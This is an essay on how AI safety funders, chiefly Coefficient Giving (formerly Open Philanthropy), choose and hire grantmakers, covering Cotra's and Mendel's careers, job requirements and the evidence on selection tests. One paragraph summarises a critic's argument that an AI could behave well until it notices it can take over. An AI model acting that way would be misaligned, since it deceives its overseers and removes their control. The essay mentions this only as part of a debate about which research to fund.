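Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that from 2015 to 2022 Open Philanthropy made most of its technical grants based on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She thought this reasonable but unsatisfying. After FTX collapsed, she made about 50 grants in six weeks to people who had lost their funding, and had no time to investigate any of them deeply. When she took over the technical portfolio in 2023, she wanted to base more of its grants on an inside view, a judgement based on one's own understanding of the problem rather than on reputation, track record or expert opinion. She wanted to be able to explain which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed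 and what would follow if it did. If a sceptic pointed out that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted to be able to say more than that funders should support a range of things.

Cotra settled on a compromise. She quickly processed renewals and requests from people the funder already knew, mostly using the old criteria, and put the rest of her effort into tests of how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can do realistic work. In late 2023 nobody knew how soon agents could use a computer as well as a person, and Cotra thought the existing tests were far too easy. Her request for proposals described what makes a good test, gave examples of strong and weak ones, and warned applicants that their tasks were probably too easy even if they thought otherwise. She describes it as by far the narrowest technical call the funder had put out, and the one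 with the most thorough justification. It led to $25 million in grants, and a broader companion call on AI's effects in the world led to another $2 million to $3 million. A large part of what the technical team gave away in 2024 therefore probably went to one question because one manager was interested in it.

Cotra is pretty happy with the result, though she says it was not a wild success. She concedes that a critic could say she might have given away twice as much, with less effort, by picking the easiest good grants in ten different areas. The case against the inside view is that it takes months, during which money goes unspent, and that at the end reasonable people still disagree and the funder still has to diversify. Cotra replies that the work changes the details, because once she had her own view, she could work with researchers to find the version of their idea that best served her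 goals. This is plausible, and the Theorem grant is another example, but neither case shows whether the gain was worth the grants that nobody had time to make. Her managers had doubts about the approach but let her try it.

In February 2025 Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro published the next request for proposals for Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy. It covered 21 research areas and offered $40 million, whereas the funder's call about a year earlier had made a careful case for a single subject. The change was partly due to the team's growing staff and budget as well as its new managers, but it's hard to imagine Cotra and her successors writing each other's calls.

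Mendel came from mathematical theory. One of his colleagues wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those fields much less well. By this account, Mendel funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Both men were recruiting for the team at the time, so they had reason to stress how much one person can do. The colleague also compares hiring Mendel with hiring nobody. A different recruit with a background in, say, the security of AI systems might have opened up that field instead, and the colleague would then have made the same claim about security grants. Mendel has since moved to another team. If Coefficient now makes fewer grants in theory, that will be stronger evidence for the colleague's account than either man's own testimony.

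Some effects of a manager's taste show up in neither grants nor rejections. A grantmaker who had recently taken on much of Open Philanthropy's technical portfolio received a list of academics who had not applied for funding but might be worth approaching. The grantmaker expected to agree with most of the suggestions, but admitted that doubts about academic culture, and about how much academic research had contributed to alignment, had probably made those conversations a lower priority.

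### The complaint about Coefficient's technical judgement

The critic who sent Coefficient a list of ten possible grantmakers thinks that most of Coefficient's staff misunderstand the problem. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* makes this case, arguing that Open Philanthropy relies too much on credentials and other visible signs of quality, and spends heavily on model testing, interpretability and academic projects that could not work on an AI far more capable than people. It recommends hiring some of the very few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits.

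This stems from a disagreement about alignment itself. Funders mostly support experiments on existing models. The critic argues that experiments can't settle the most dangerous case, in which an AI behaves well until it correctly notices that it is strong enough to take over, because nobody could run that test and survive a bad result. On this view, the field needs philosophical and mathematical theory that would justify trusting a system before anyone builds it. Someone who thinks researchers can learn a good deal about future models from current ones will see the same theoretical proposals as vague and hard to check. Each side will think the other has poor taste, and the evidence that could resolve the disagreement may come too late to be useful.

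After three calls with Coefficient, the critic softened somewhat, concluding that it could fund this kind of work and that some of its staff, including Mendel, understood a fair amount of the argument. Most did not, partly because nearly everyone who talks to grantmakers wants money for something specific and so teaches them poorly. The critic also blamed the theorists, who often fail to describe experimental work in terms its supporters would recognise, and so don't win their trust. One new grantmaker who understood the hard problems deeply, and had the confidence to disagree with colleagues and the good humour to persuade them, might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money.

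That estimate is a guess, and only someone who shares the critic's idea of "well directed" could check it. The critic has also helped projects that received money from these funders, though without taking a salary from them. The critic believes that Open Philanthropy's grants were a lot better before Holden Karnofsky, who led its AI work, left. But Cotra, who worked for Karnofsky, remembers most technical grants in those years resting on rough judgements about people. Those judgements may have been good, or the critic may agree more with the people Open Philanthropy trusted then.

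Coefficient's staff accept a good part of the complaint. Mendel wrote in November 2025 that the team's strategy was underdeveloped. He added that if the team wasn't funding something readers wished it would, it probably hadn't had time to think about the subject or lacked the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. His colleague suspected that other neglected fields were as large as interpretability and theory, and said that outsiders underrate how far a new grantmaker opens up a field instead of just improving decisions in existing ones. Neither conceded that the critic had identified the biggest gap, but a funder doesn't have to be convinced of that to hire one person who believes it. The hire would cost one salary and some weak theory grants if the critic is wrong, while without it the team would go on missing the best proposals if the critic is right.

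The same argument applies outside technical research. The critic who had run an AI policy nonprofit counts about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the field's grantmaking teams. He thinks this helps explain why funders keep paying for new policy ideas when there are already a dozen good ones that nobody is drafting as bills or lobbying for. He has a stake in this, but people do find it easier to see merit in work that resembles their own.

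### Hiring for variety

A funder is less likely to miss an unusual but excellent proposal if its managers think differently from one another. Suppose that any one manager has a 10% chance of seeing such a proposal's merit. If five managers think alike, they will all see it or all miss it, so the chance that at least one of them sees it is still 10%. If the five judge independently, the chance is 41%. Real managers fall somewhere in between, because they read the same papers and go to the same workshops.

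Variety also raises the chances of an unusual and terrible proposal, which matters in a field where some research meant to make AI safer may also make it more powerful. A second person's approval is a sensible protection, but it can cancel the benefit of variety. If the approver must independently see an unusual proposal's merit, and has a 10% chance of doing so, the proposal's chances drop from 41% to about 4%. It would be better for the approver to check for possible harm, conflicts of interest and plain mistakes, and leave the manager who knows the field to judge the proposal's promise. ARPA-E comes close to this by nearly always accepting the director's recommendation.

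A funder with an open post should look at what its current staff can't judge, starting with the proposals they put off or rejected in the past year because nobody understood them. A team with one excellent interpretability specialist will usually gain more from a slightly weaker candidate who knows a field nobody covers than from a second interpretability specialist. A candidate who disagrees with the team about what matters may be valuable for that reason, if the disagreement is well informed.

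Managers also differ in the kind of work they do well. Elliott told Statecraft that some of DARPA's best managers were visionaries who set ambitious goals and left the details to others, while some were organisers who could take a half-formed idea and get it finished. He thinks neither kind is better and each suits different programmes. Starting a new line of alignment theory probably calls for a visionary, and helping a nonprofit grow from ten people to fifty probably calls for an organiser. Elliott's own mistakes were in management and had little to do with taste. He was slow to learn how much of the job was managing people, and he ran so many programmes at once that he couldn't keep up with them all.

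The variety that new people bring is wasted if they have to carry out someone else's vision. Cotra struggled to hire a team for her inside-view programme because candidates had to share an idea she had not yet fully worked out. Several people then worked part-time on her call for agent tests, and she suspects she might have got through the grants faster alone. Mendel's colleague, by contrast, left interpretability and theory largely to the person who knew them better.

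## Choosing the abilities to require and testing for them

Few applicants will be equally strong in technical judgement, contacts among researchers and experience of running grants. A funder writing a job description has to decide which of these a new manager must have on the first day. That depends on how long each takes to develop and whether a colleague or adviser could provide it in the meantime.

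Technical judgement takes the longest to develop. When Coefficient Giving advertised for its technical team in November 2025, it said it expected to rely heavily on grantmakers' inside views of individual grants and often of whole research agendas. An outside specialist can supply part of this judgement by reading a proposal in an afternoon and saying whether the experiment would work. But specialists disagree, and 80,000 Hours notes that grantmakers then need enough background to decide whom to trust. Advisers also tend to comment only on proposals that reach the funder, so they are little help in noticing what nobody has proposed.

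Programme managers can gain breadth faster than depth. Hazell (2026) reports in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that even a week or so of shallow investigation could turn up exciting opportunities in an area his team had never properly examined. His work has included crash courses in American tort law and the EU's hiring problems. A funder can therefore ask for depth in one part of alignment and evidence that the candidate has learned another subject quickly.

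Contacts are easier for colleagues to share. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, says it helps to be well networked, and Coefficient's advertisement lists building relationships with leading researchers as one of the job's duties. A colleague can introduce a newcomer to twenty researchers in a month, but learning whose recommendations to trust takes longer, probably a year or more of seeing how recommended people turn out. Until then, the newcomer should make reference calls with someone who knows the referees.

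Funding experience is the quickest to gain and the easiest to supply. The four people Muehlhauser's team hired at the start of their careers were moving large sums within 18 months. DARPA often hires people who have never run a grant programme. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who went there from Tufts University in 2011, compares the work to running a university laboratory on a larger scale in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021). A professor writes grant proposals and supervises doctoral students, while a programme manager writes the call for proposals and supervises research groups. Contractors also gave her technical and administrative support, specialists negotiated the contracts, and a committee of government experts helped her assess proposals.

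A small foundation's first alignment hire needs to know already how to set milestones, check a budget and end a grant, whereas the fourth hire on an established team can learn these things from colleagues.

Some abilities are hard to teach, and colleagues can't supply them for someone who lacks them. Mendel says his team has turned down some strong researchers because grantmaking needs skills that matter less in research. These may include the qualities Hazell lists in a good grantmaker: noticing gaps, preferring breadth to depth, judging whether a particular team will deliver, starting work that nobody has defined, and explaining a case clearly to senior people. He warns that someone who wants to spend six months on one research question will probably be unhappy in the job. A job description for an alignment programme manager should require these qualities and depth in one technical field.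 It should treat contacts and funding experience as advantages, unless nobody else on the staff has them.

### Requirements by level

Coefficient's technical advertisement offered two routes into the higher grades, one for people from the field and one for people with a career elsewhere.

| Grade | Years in technical AI safety | Alternative route | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior program associate | 0.5–2 | None given | Investigating and recommending grants |
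| Associate program officer | 2–4 | 0.5–2 years in the field and at least 3 in other professional work | Developing strategy for an area, creating new grants, looking after the largest grantees |
| Senior program officer | 5 or more | At least 2 years in the field and 6 in other professional work | Managing a large share of the budget, other grantmakers and big projects |

Coefficient counts as experience any period in which a person spent much of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety, such as a research master's degree or a mentorship programme. Published safety research is useful, especially for senior posts, but not required. Coefficient looks for the same abilities at every grade: well-considered views on AI risk, technical literacy, judgement, productivity, clear writing and a willingness to push large, undefined projects through. People in more senior posts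 take charge of more work.

Coefficient Giving said that applicants to the other teams hiring in May 2026 did not need technical expertise or the ability to replicate a technical paper. It added that many of its most effective biosecurity grantmakers had no background in biology. This is some evidence that a good generalist can fund a technical field. However, the biosecurity team puts much of its effort into launching organisations, and a programme that chooses between lines of alignment research depends more on technical detail.

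ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency on the ARPA model, looks for different traits. Its 2026 list begins with a bold question the candidate wants to answer. The candidate must also have an "unlock", meaning a recent change or insight that makes the problem solvable now. Other traits include reasoning from first principles, managing risk in stages, mastering new technical fields quickly, and a record of attracting strong people to a team. Candidates should also want to build something and hand it on. The agency has one grade of programme manager, which requires a master's or doctorate in science, engineering or medicine and only one professional job after the degree.

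Coefficient mostly asks how well candidates would judge and improve other people's ideas, while ARPA-H asks what programme they would start. An alignment funder that plans to do active grantmaking should borrow two items from ARPA-H's list. The first is the unlock, which requires a candidate to explain why an alignment problem that ten years of work hasn't solved might be solvable now. The second is a record of recruiting, which matters because someone has to persuade founders and researchers to take the project on. The degree rule is less useful, since it would have excluded Aidan Ewart, who joined Coefficient's technical team after an undergraduate degree and a research fellowship.

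A job description should also say plainly what has ruled people out before. Coefficient's May round drew over 1,500 applications for about a dozen posts, according to a rejection email that an applicant posted under Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The email said that successful candidates had stood out partly through meaningful earlier involvement with AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. The applicant was angry that Coefficient had extended its deadline for lack of applications and encouraged doubtful people to apply, then rejected so many. A funder can receive a thousand applications and still be short of good ones, since only a few dozen may be plausible. But the anger is fair where an advertisement could have told people in a sentence that they had little chance.

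### Grantmakers from mainstream foundations

The critic who found no former foundation grantmakers on AI safety teams wants the large funders to hire at least ten. Besides the shortage of candidates, he cites a lack of feedback. A funder fighting malaria can learn from case numbers which of its grants worked, but AI safety grantmakers seldom see such results. He argues that they have therefore learned their methods mostly from one another, and that years in the job have taught them less than they usually would. Foundation staff would bring written criteria, numerical scores and the habit of giving applicants reasons.

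He had run such competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing the flats it had promised. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the final scores determined the ranking. He proposes a looser system for AI safety funders, in which grantmakers could overrule the total score if they wrote down their reasons.

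He also proposed that experienced foundation staff work full time on budgets, staffing plans and performance targets, while part-time advisers judge the research. This fits the supply of people rather well. An experienced fund manager had told him that very few qualified people want to make AI safety grants full time, but many would advise or work about ten hours a week. The same manager added that a funder spends as long checking a part-timer's judgement as a full-timer's, but gets perhaps a quarter as much work.

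Another similar proposal was to retrain experienced grantmakers from neighbouring fields. The reply was that active grantmaking depends more on knowing the subject. A foundation officer with a good panel could rank fifty interpretability proposals sensibly, but someone has to understand the research to see that all fifty rest on the same doubtful assumption and to write a call for work that avoids it. An adviser could do that, but the adviser would then be designing the programme, and the funder would have hired the wrong person to manage it.

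Mainstream methods work in the housing example because flats can be counted. They stop working for alignment research because nobody can measure how much a paper on deceptive models reduced the risk of catastrophe. A scoring sheet for alignment proposals would still be useful, because a manager would have to write down why a familiar group got money and an unfamiliar one didn't.

For a funder with several technical grantmakers and a backlog of renewals, an officer from a science foundation would be a sensible next hire. That person could take over budgets, governance checks, feedback to applicants and help with setting up new nonprofits, while learning the field well enough to qualify under Coefficient's alternative route. Coefficient did something similar when it brought Ben Bateman, who has a background in nonprofit operations, into its technical team. A funder hiring its only alignment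 specialist should look for technical judgement first.

### How well selection methods predict performance

Psychologists measure a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the figures employers had relied on since 1998 and found most of them too high.

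The error was in a statistical adjustment. People who get hired usually vary less than applicants do, which makes a test look less predictive than it is, so earlier reviewers raised the correlations to compensate. But they based the size of the adjustment on studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing staff, which make up about 80% of the evidence and generally need a much smaller adjustment.

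| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Range covering the middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against a standard they agreed on beforehand. An unstructured interview is an ordinary conversation, and it predicts job performance less than half as well. In a work sample test, candidates do part of the job.

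Years of experience predict almost nothing about how well someone will do a job, so they are a poor basis for ranking applicants in the way some advertisements do. However, the studies mostly compare people who already hold the same job, so they don't show that a complete beginner would do as well. A funder can require a minimum number of years and give no extra credit for more.

None of this research is about grantmakers. It mostly measures performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor who seldom learns how grants turned out may reward persuasive write-ups. Some psychologists also think the figures were revised down too far. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that this objection applies only in unusual conditions, such as when an employer had chosen its staff very selectively by a method closely resembling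 the new test. Structured interviews do better than unstructured ones on both the original and the revised figures, so a funder can choose them before the dispute is settled.

Combining methods helps a good deal. Sackett and colleagues calculated a validity of 0.61 for six common measures together, including structured interviews, ability tests and scored background questions. They also report that white candidates outscore Black candidates by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on work samples, compared with about a quarter on structured interviews. A funder that uses a work test alone as an early cut may end up with a less racially diverse shortlist than it intended.

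### Building the test

Coefficient's technical round began with a CV and written answers to questions. Candidates who advanced did a paid work test of six to eight hours, then interviews. Coefficient planned to make offers in February 2026, but Matt MacDermott and Ewart started in January, so it either moved faster for them or hired them outside the round. In the May round, according to the rejection email, the best applicants wrote project proposals with plausible and creative reasoning, and did well on a brief assignment that rewarded clear writing and careful handling of uncertainty. A funder can learn more from small work samples like these than from a CV.

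A work test for an alignment post could contain three short proposals: one with a flaw in the experimental design, one sound but dull, and one from a famous group but with a thin plan. The candidate decides which to fund, lists questions for the applicants and writes a page for a colleague outside the field. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks first for whatever would make him say no soonest, to avoid stringing applicants along. A test can check whether candidates do the same by giving them more material than they can read in the time allowed. The assessors should agree on what a good answer contains before they read any submissions.

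Candidates can now get an AI model to draft most of a memo like this. Coefficient says it may use AI to detect whether applicants did so, but detection is a weak defence. A funder would do better to follow the written test with half an hour of live discussion, in which an assessor introduces a new fact, such as the lead researcher leaving, and asks what that changes.

Interviews are a good way to test how well candidates judge people. 80,000 Hours describes a case, blended from several real ones, that would make a good question. A grant applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but they have since taken anger management training and seem to get on with their current team. Interviewers can ask whether the candidate would fund the applicant and how they would watch for further problems. They can then score whether the candidate thinks of ringing the former staff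 and whether the proposed monitoring would work. They can also ask how people the candidate has hired or recommended have performed.

ARPA agencies build their selection around a pitch. ARPA-H's *Program Manager Application* calls for a three-page programme concept and up to five further ideas of one paragraph each, because managers launch a new programme every year to 18 months. If the ideas look promising, a technical lead meets the candidate and helps refine the ideas. After a couple of rounds, the candidate may give a talk to the staff and meet the leadership. ARPA-H still accepts applications but has stopped reviewing them because of a White House hiring order of July 2025.

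In the written concept, candidates must answer a list of questions that goes back to George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s. They explain without jargon what they want to do, how people do it today, what is new in their approach, who would care if it worked, and what it would cost. They also propose "mid-term and final exams" to show whether the programme is succeeding. ARPA-H has added a question about how others might misuse the programme, and an alignment funder should keep that question.

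When Fisher pitched her own programme to DARPA, most people thought that formal methods worked only on toy problems, so a panel scoring only for agreement with expert opinion would have marked her down. She persuaded DARPA to spend $80 million on using them to make vehicles hard to hack. In 2017, professional hackers who already had access to one part of a helicopter's computer tried to break into the rest during a flight, and failed.

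Few ARPA managers end up running exactly the programme they pitched, so the quality of the idea matters less than how the candidate handles it. The refining stage is the most informative, because much of the daily work is steering someone else's half-formed plan and having one's own steered. The colleague who helps the candidate shouldn't also score the talk, since by then they have a stake in it. A pitch also favours confident speakers and barely tests passive grantmaking.

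Old applications can fill that gap. A funder could remove the names from six applications it received about three years ago, including some it rejected, and ask candidates what they would have done. The funder knows how the funded projects went and can find out whether the rejected ones happened anyway. Six cases are too few to score candidates by how the projects turned out, because luck would affect the scores more than skill. It makes more sense to check whether candidates foresaw the problems that arose. Marking them down for disagreeing with the original decision would select for people who think like the current staff. The funder should get applicants' consent to use their proposals this way. Effective Altruism Funds publishes reports on its grants that could also serve as test cases, but 80,000 Hours advises aspiring grantmakers to practise on those reports, so some candidates will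 know the cases.

For candidates who have already made grants, grantees are valuable references. Current grantees have reason to be kind, so the funder should call people whose grants have ended and at least one person the candidate turned down. The questions should be specific, such as what the candidate changed in the grantee's plan and when the grantee first learned that renewal was in doubt. If the candidate is a researcher who has never made a grant, former students, co-authors or colleagues can describe how the candidate's advice turned out. An older estimate puts the validity of reference checks at 0.26, but Sackett and colleagues left it out of their revision for lack of information.

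### More applicants or a better test

How much effort should go into testing, and how much into finding more candidates? A simple model helps. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that test scores and the quality of later work both follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is the test's validity. The funder hires the top scorer. Then:

expected quality of the hire = validity × expected maximum of *n* normal draws

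The result is in standard deviations above the average applicant. The expected maximum is 0.85 for three draws and 1.54 for ten.

If a test has a validity of 0.4, about that of a good structured interview, the top scorer of three applicants should turn out 0.34 standard deviations above average, and the top scorer of ten 0.62. Raising the validity to 0.6 with three applicants gives 0.51, as does keeping it at 0.4 and finding three more applicants. Using the better test with ten applicants gives 0.92.

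The larger pool also helps when candidates refuse offers. If the top scorer of three declines, the runner-up's expected quality is exactly average. With ten applicants and a validity of 0.4, the runner-up's expected quality is 0.40 standard deviations above average, slightly better than that of the top scorer of three. Coefficient was in a worse position than either in 2024, when Mendel was its last candidate.

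The model assumes that the additional applicants are as good on average as the first ones, so *n* is the number of people who could plausibly do the job. Most of the 1,500 applications in May would not count. Finding six plausible candidates for a senior alignment post instead of three probably takes months of approaching people who are happy in their current jobs. Adding a scored interview to a work test takes a few days, so a funder should do that first. What a standard deviation is worth in grants depends on how much managers differ, and there is little evidence on that.

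### Whether to lower the hiring bar

Sometimes the best applicant is decent but clearly weaker than the funder had hoped, and the funder has to decide whether to make an offer or leave the post empty for a year.

As another illustration, suppose a strong candidate will certainly be available in a year. Let *q* be the value of the weaker manager's grants relative to the strong manager's, *d* the share of their value that grants lose through a year's delay, and *s* the cost of the extra supervision, on the same scale. Hiring now is worth *q* − *s* and waiting is worth 1 − *d*, so the weaker manager is the better choice if:

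*q* > 1 − *d* + *s*

If waiting for a stronger manager loses a fifth of the value of the grants and supervising a weaker one loses a tenth, hiring the weaker one now is better only if their grants are more than 90% as good. A funder who expects transformative AI soon might put the loss from delay at half, which lowers the threshold to 60%. On a budget of $30 million, losing a tenth to supervision means that senior colleagues give up $3 million worth of good grants of their own.

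If the strong candidate has only a one in two chance of turning up each year, and the costs stay the same, the value of waiting falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and the threshold from 90% to 77%. But the threshold rises to 98% if the weaker manager would fill the only post for five years and need the extra supervision only in the first, because a funder would then be weighing one year's delay against five years of weaker grants. A funder with room to hire both people can ignore this, and with Coefficient's budget that is probably the usual case.

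Harmful grants can change whether the funder should hire the weaker manager or wait. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash and low-quality research that discredited a promising approach. Suppose the weaker manager's grants are normally 95% as good as the strong manager's, which passes the 90% test, but 3% of the money goes to harmful projects that the strong manager would have avoided. If each harmful dollar cancels the good done by two good dollars, the overall value drops to 86%, and the funder should wait. If a second reader catches two-thirds of the harmful grants and the money goes to ordinary ones instead, the value rises to 92%. With a delay cost of half, the weaker manager passes even without a second reader, unless each harmful dollar cancels the good done by about eleven good dollars.

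Mendel's team expected to lower its bar slightly in the 2025 round because it badly wanted to fill the posts. He opposed lowering it much because he thought that would do diffuse, long-term harm, though he acknowledged that the team might have the balance wrong. He did not specify the harm, but a weak grantmaker could encourage researchers to write the wrong proposals, lose the trust of the best ones and later help choose new colleagues. The formula leaves out these harms, so it makes hiring the weaker person look somewhat better than it is.

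Muehlhauser's more definite reason for sometimes passing over the runner-up is that managers' time is scarce. One unconvinced reader of his post replied that Coefficient should hire more managers, but that would take time because experienced managers are even harder to find than grantmakers. Another suspected that the staff simply liked belonging to an elite group. A third asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead, while another reader had the impression that AI safety funders were already less rigorous than a year earlier. Shorter investigations save time on renewals and small grants, but they make a weak manager's mistakes harder to catch.

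Muehlhauser also concedes that Coefficient judges who is above the bar from limited contact with each candidate. If a test has a validity of 0.4 and one candidate scores half a standard deviation below another, the lower scorer still has a 44% chance of being better at the job. A funder that rejects everyone just below the bar will therefore lose some excellent managers.

A funder can test a candidate by giving them a trial budget. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient start a programme of very small grants, open to many more people, and give the best of them bigger budgets and eventually full-time jobs. Fellowships attached to grantmaking teams can serve a similar purpose. An older estimate puts the validity of job trials at 0.44, though Sackett and colleagues set it aside along with the one for reference checks. A three-month trial will usually end before the outcomes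 of the grants are known, so the funder has to look at the candidate's reasons, how quickly they make decisions and what applicants say about their conversations with them. Small grants to individuals also show little about whether a candidate could build an organisation. To test this, a near-miss candidate could spend part of the trial planning one larger project and finding someone to lead it, with a senior colleague deciding whether to release the money.

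## Moving researchers into grantmaking

Most people who can judge alignment research well are busy doing it, and they would give up much of what they like about their work by moving into grantmaking. The biggest loss is usually the chance to study one question in depth for months. A programme manager may need to form a view on three unrelated proposals within days, relying on other people for many of the details.

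Researchers who move usually stop publishing too. A year into the job, Mendel wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he didn't expect to have his name on any papers in the foreseeable future. Few people outside the funder learn who was responsible for a good grant, because the grantees' names are on the paper and the manager's reasoning stays in an internal document. Hazell counts this among the job's drawbacks, though he says grantmakers get some status from being known to shape the field.

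Confidentiality also makes the job harder to leave, because a lab can read a candidate's papers and code but not their confidential write-ups. Someone who hasn't run an experiment for three years also has to show that they still can. Some researchers will miss speaking freely. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her instinct was to explain and answer back, but Open Philanthropy had to be more cautious in public than many of its grantees because so many projects would suffer if its opponents damaged it.

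In return, researchers who become grantmakers get influence and a view of the whole field, including private information about how grantees are doing. These gains make up for the losses much more for some people than for others, as the careers of Mendel and Cotra show.

### Mendel

Mendel joined the technical team in late 2024 from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. By his own account, he was about as much of a research type as anyone there. He spent most of his time on odd theoretical mathematics, and worked and slept when and where he liked. In his new job he had a manager, a team and a long list of tasks.

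He enjoyed grantmaking more than he had expected. He still spent a decent share of his time on technical questions, mostly talking with leading researchers, but also reading papers and arguing about AI safety at conferences. He had less time for low-level detail, but he found that thinking about strategy satisfied much of the same curiosity as research, as long as the strategy stayed connected to the technical substance.

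The way Coefficient divided the work helped. It had many generalist grantmakers and few technical specialists, so it tried not to waste the specialists' time. On large grants, Mendel often worked with a generalist, who checked things like whether the organisation had a healthy board while he considered whether its research was promising. His manager kept pushing him to take on bigger projects, and he thinks this made him more ambitious. He could also see the results of his grants. At conferences he met people who wouldn't have been there without them, and a junior researcher mentioned that they had just got a job at an organisation whose expansion he had funded.

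Mendel wrote this to attract applicants and so probably left out some bad weeks. But most of it describes working arrangements that a candidate could ask about at interview.

### Cotra

Cotra's move into grantmaking was slower and much harder. She joined the organisation in July 2016, at 21, and made no grants for more than six years. Instead, she wrote long reports on when transformative AI might arrive and how it could lead to disaster. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, wanted that research done in-house. She thinks that under different leaders the organisation would probably have paid an outside institute to do it.

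Her first grants were the 50 or so emergency ones that followed the collapse of FTX. She liked parts of the work but disliked being unable to look into anything in depth. Everyone who had worked on the technical programme had left, so she took over leading it and set out to rebuild it around inside views.

Karnofsky then stepped away. He and Cotra had worked together by arguing over the substance of her work, and the remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. She wrote them a long memo on how the programme should choose its grants, hoping they would argue with her about it, but they let her go ahead. She found it lonely to have more freedom than most new managers get.

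Hiring a team didn't solve this, partly because she found it hard to delegate. She had often asked people to write up her ideas, then spent longer editing their drafts than she would have spent writing them herself, and something similar happened with grantmakers. She was worn out, and in September 2024 she took four months off.

During the break she concluded that she wanted to advise the centre of an organisation, but had been running something like a small start-up inside one. She also saw that her urge to get to the bottom of things did not suit grantmaking. She told 80,000 Hours that if she had graduated in 2022 instead of 2016, she would probably have trained as a safety researcher and never applied to Open Philanthropy.

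Cotra still returned from leave to help Emily Oehlsen, the new director of the funder's work on catastrophic risks, understand what the teams had funded and what they were planning. She worked more than she had just before her leave and found it easier, but she still wanted to work in more depth. After a work trial, she joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. She assesses the risk of people losing control of advanced AI there, according to METR's page *Ajeya Cotra*.

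*I'm never satisfied*, which Cotra wrote about six months after leaving, complicates the impression that she was a researcher in the wrong job. For a decade she had thrown herself into one project after another for 6 to 18 months, lost faith in it, and then spent months searching for something better. This happened with research, forecasting and business operations as well as with grantmaking, and it was happening again at METR when she wrote. The big improvement at METR was a close team, including a co-author who was available day or night during the most intense writing, and she wrote that she had never realised working could be so easy.

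### What made the difference

Mendel and Cotra worked on the same programme for the same funder, and he arrived at about the time she went on leave. Both were free to follow their own judgement, so that freedom doesn't explain why one settled and the other didn't.

The support each had explains more of the difference between Mendel's and Cotra's experiences. Mendel joined colleagues who already knew how to run grants, and his manager took an interest in his work. Cotra had to process renewals, develop a new approach and recruit people to carry it out, while losing the manager she relied on. Mendel's task was also clearer, because the team needed someone who understood interpretability and theory, whereas Cotra had to define her own task and then defend it. They also differ in temperament, as Mendel was content to understand a line of research well enough to back it, while Cotra wanted an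 answer to the counterargument and then to the reply.

Cotra's return in 2025 partly tests this, because she had the same employer but a new manager, and the work became easier. But she was advising by then, so the change of task may have mattered as much as the change of manager. Both accounts also come from moments that favoured their conclusions, since Mendel was recruiting and Cotra was explaining why she might leave, and two people's experiences are limited evidence. Still, a funder can influence the team, the manager and the task, even though it can't alter a recruit's appetite for depth.

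Other researchers have also moved between research and grantmaking. Max Nadeau had worked on the robustness and interpretability of machine learning before Cotra hired him in 2023, and he is still on the technical team. Catherine Olsson had been a research engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI before she joined Open Philanthropy as a grantmaker in January 2019 (Levine, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, 2019). She left in 2021, as did her two main colleagues on the programme, and by August 2022 she was doing interpretability research at Anthropic (The Gradient Podcast, *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage*, 2022). Two years or more of grantmaking had not prevented a frontier lab from hiring her, though labs had fewer experienced applicants to choose from then than they have now.

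Joe Carlsmith's case is different because the funder employed him mainly as a researcher. He worked there full time from the beginning of 2019 until late 2025, when he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He had published essays under his own name throughout, so Anthropic could see how he thought, whereas most grantmakers have no similar public writing to show an employer.

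### Whether a researcher does more good by making grants

Funders recruit researchers largely by arguing that they can have more impact by paying for many people's work than by doing their own. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to fund dozens or even hundreds of full-time workers in the first year. Hazell suggests that people considering the job imagine having $10 million to $30 million and a year to find founders and launch calls for proposals, then compare the likely results with what they would achieve alone. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that Mendel had obviously affected theory and interpretability far more than he would have by working on them himself.

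The argument for moving a researcher into grantmaking holds only if the post would otherwise stay empty, the grants would otherwise not be made, and the researcher is as good at choosing research to fund as at doing research.

The claim that the post would otherwise go unfilled has decent support, because Coefficient has often hired fewer people in a round than it planned. But it may not hold in every round, and applicants can't see who else has applied. Mendel said that people who were applying only because of the shortage could say so on the form, and the team would tell them if it had more good candidates than it could hire. Every funder that uses this argument to recruit should make the same offer.

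It is harder to show that the grants wouldn't otherwise happen, since colleagues or other funders would make some of them anyway and others would only be delayed. Counting the people a grant supports can also overstate its effect. If a grant funds ten researchers and eight would otherwise have worked at another safety organisation, it has added only two people to the field. The argument is strongest for projects the manager helped create, such as Theorem, and for grants that bring new people into the field.

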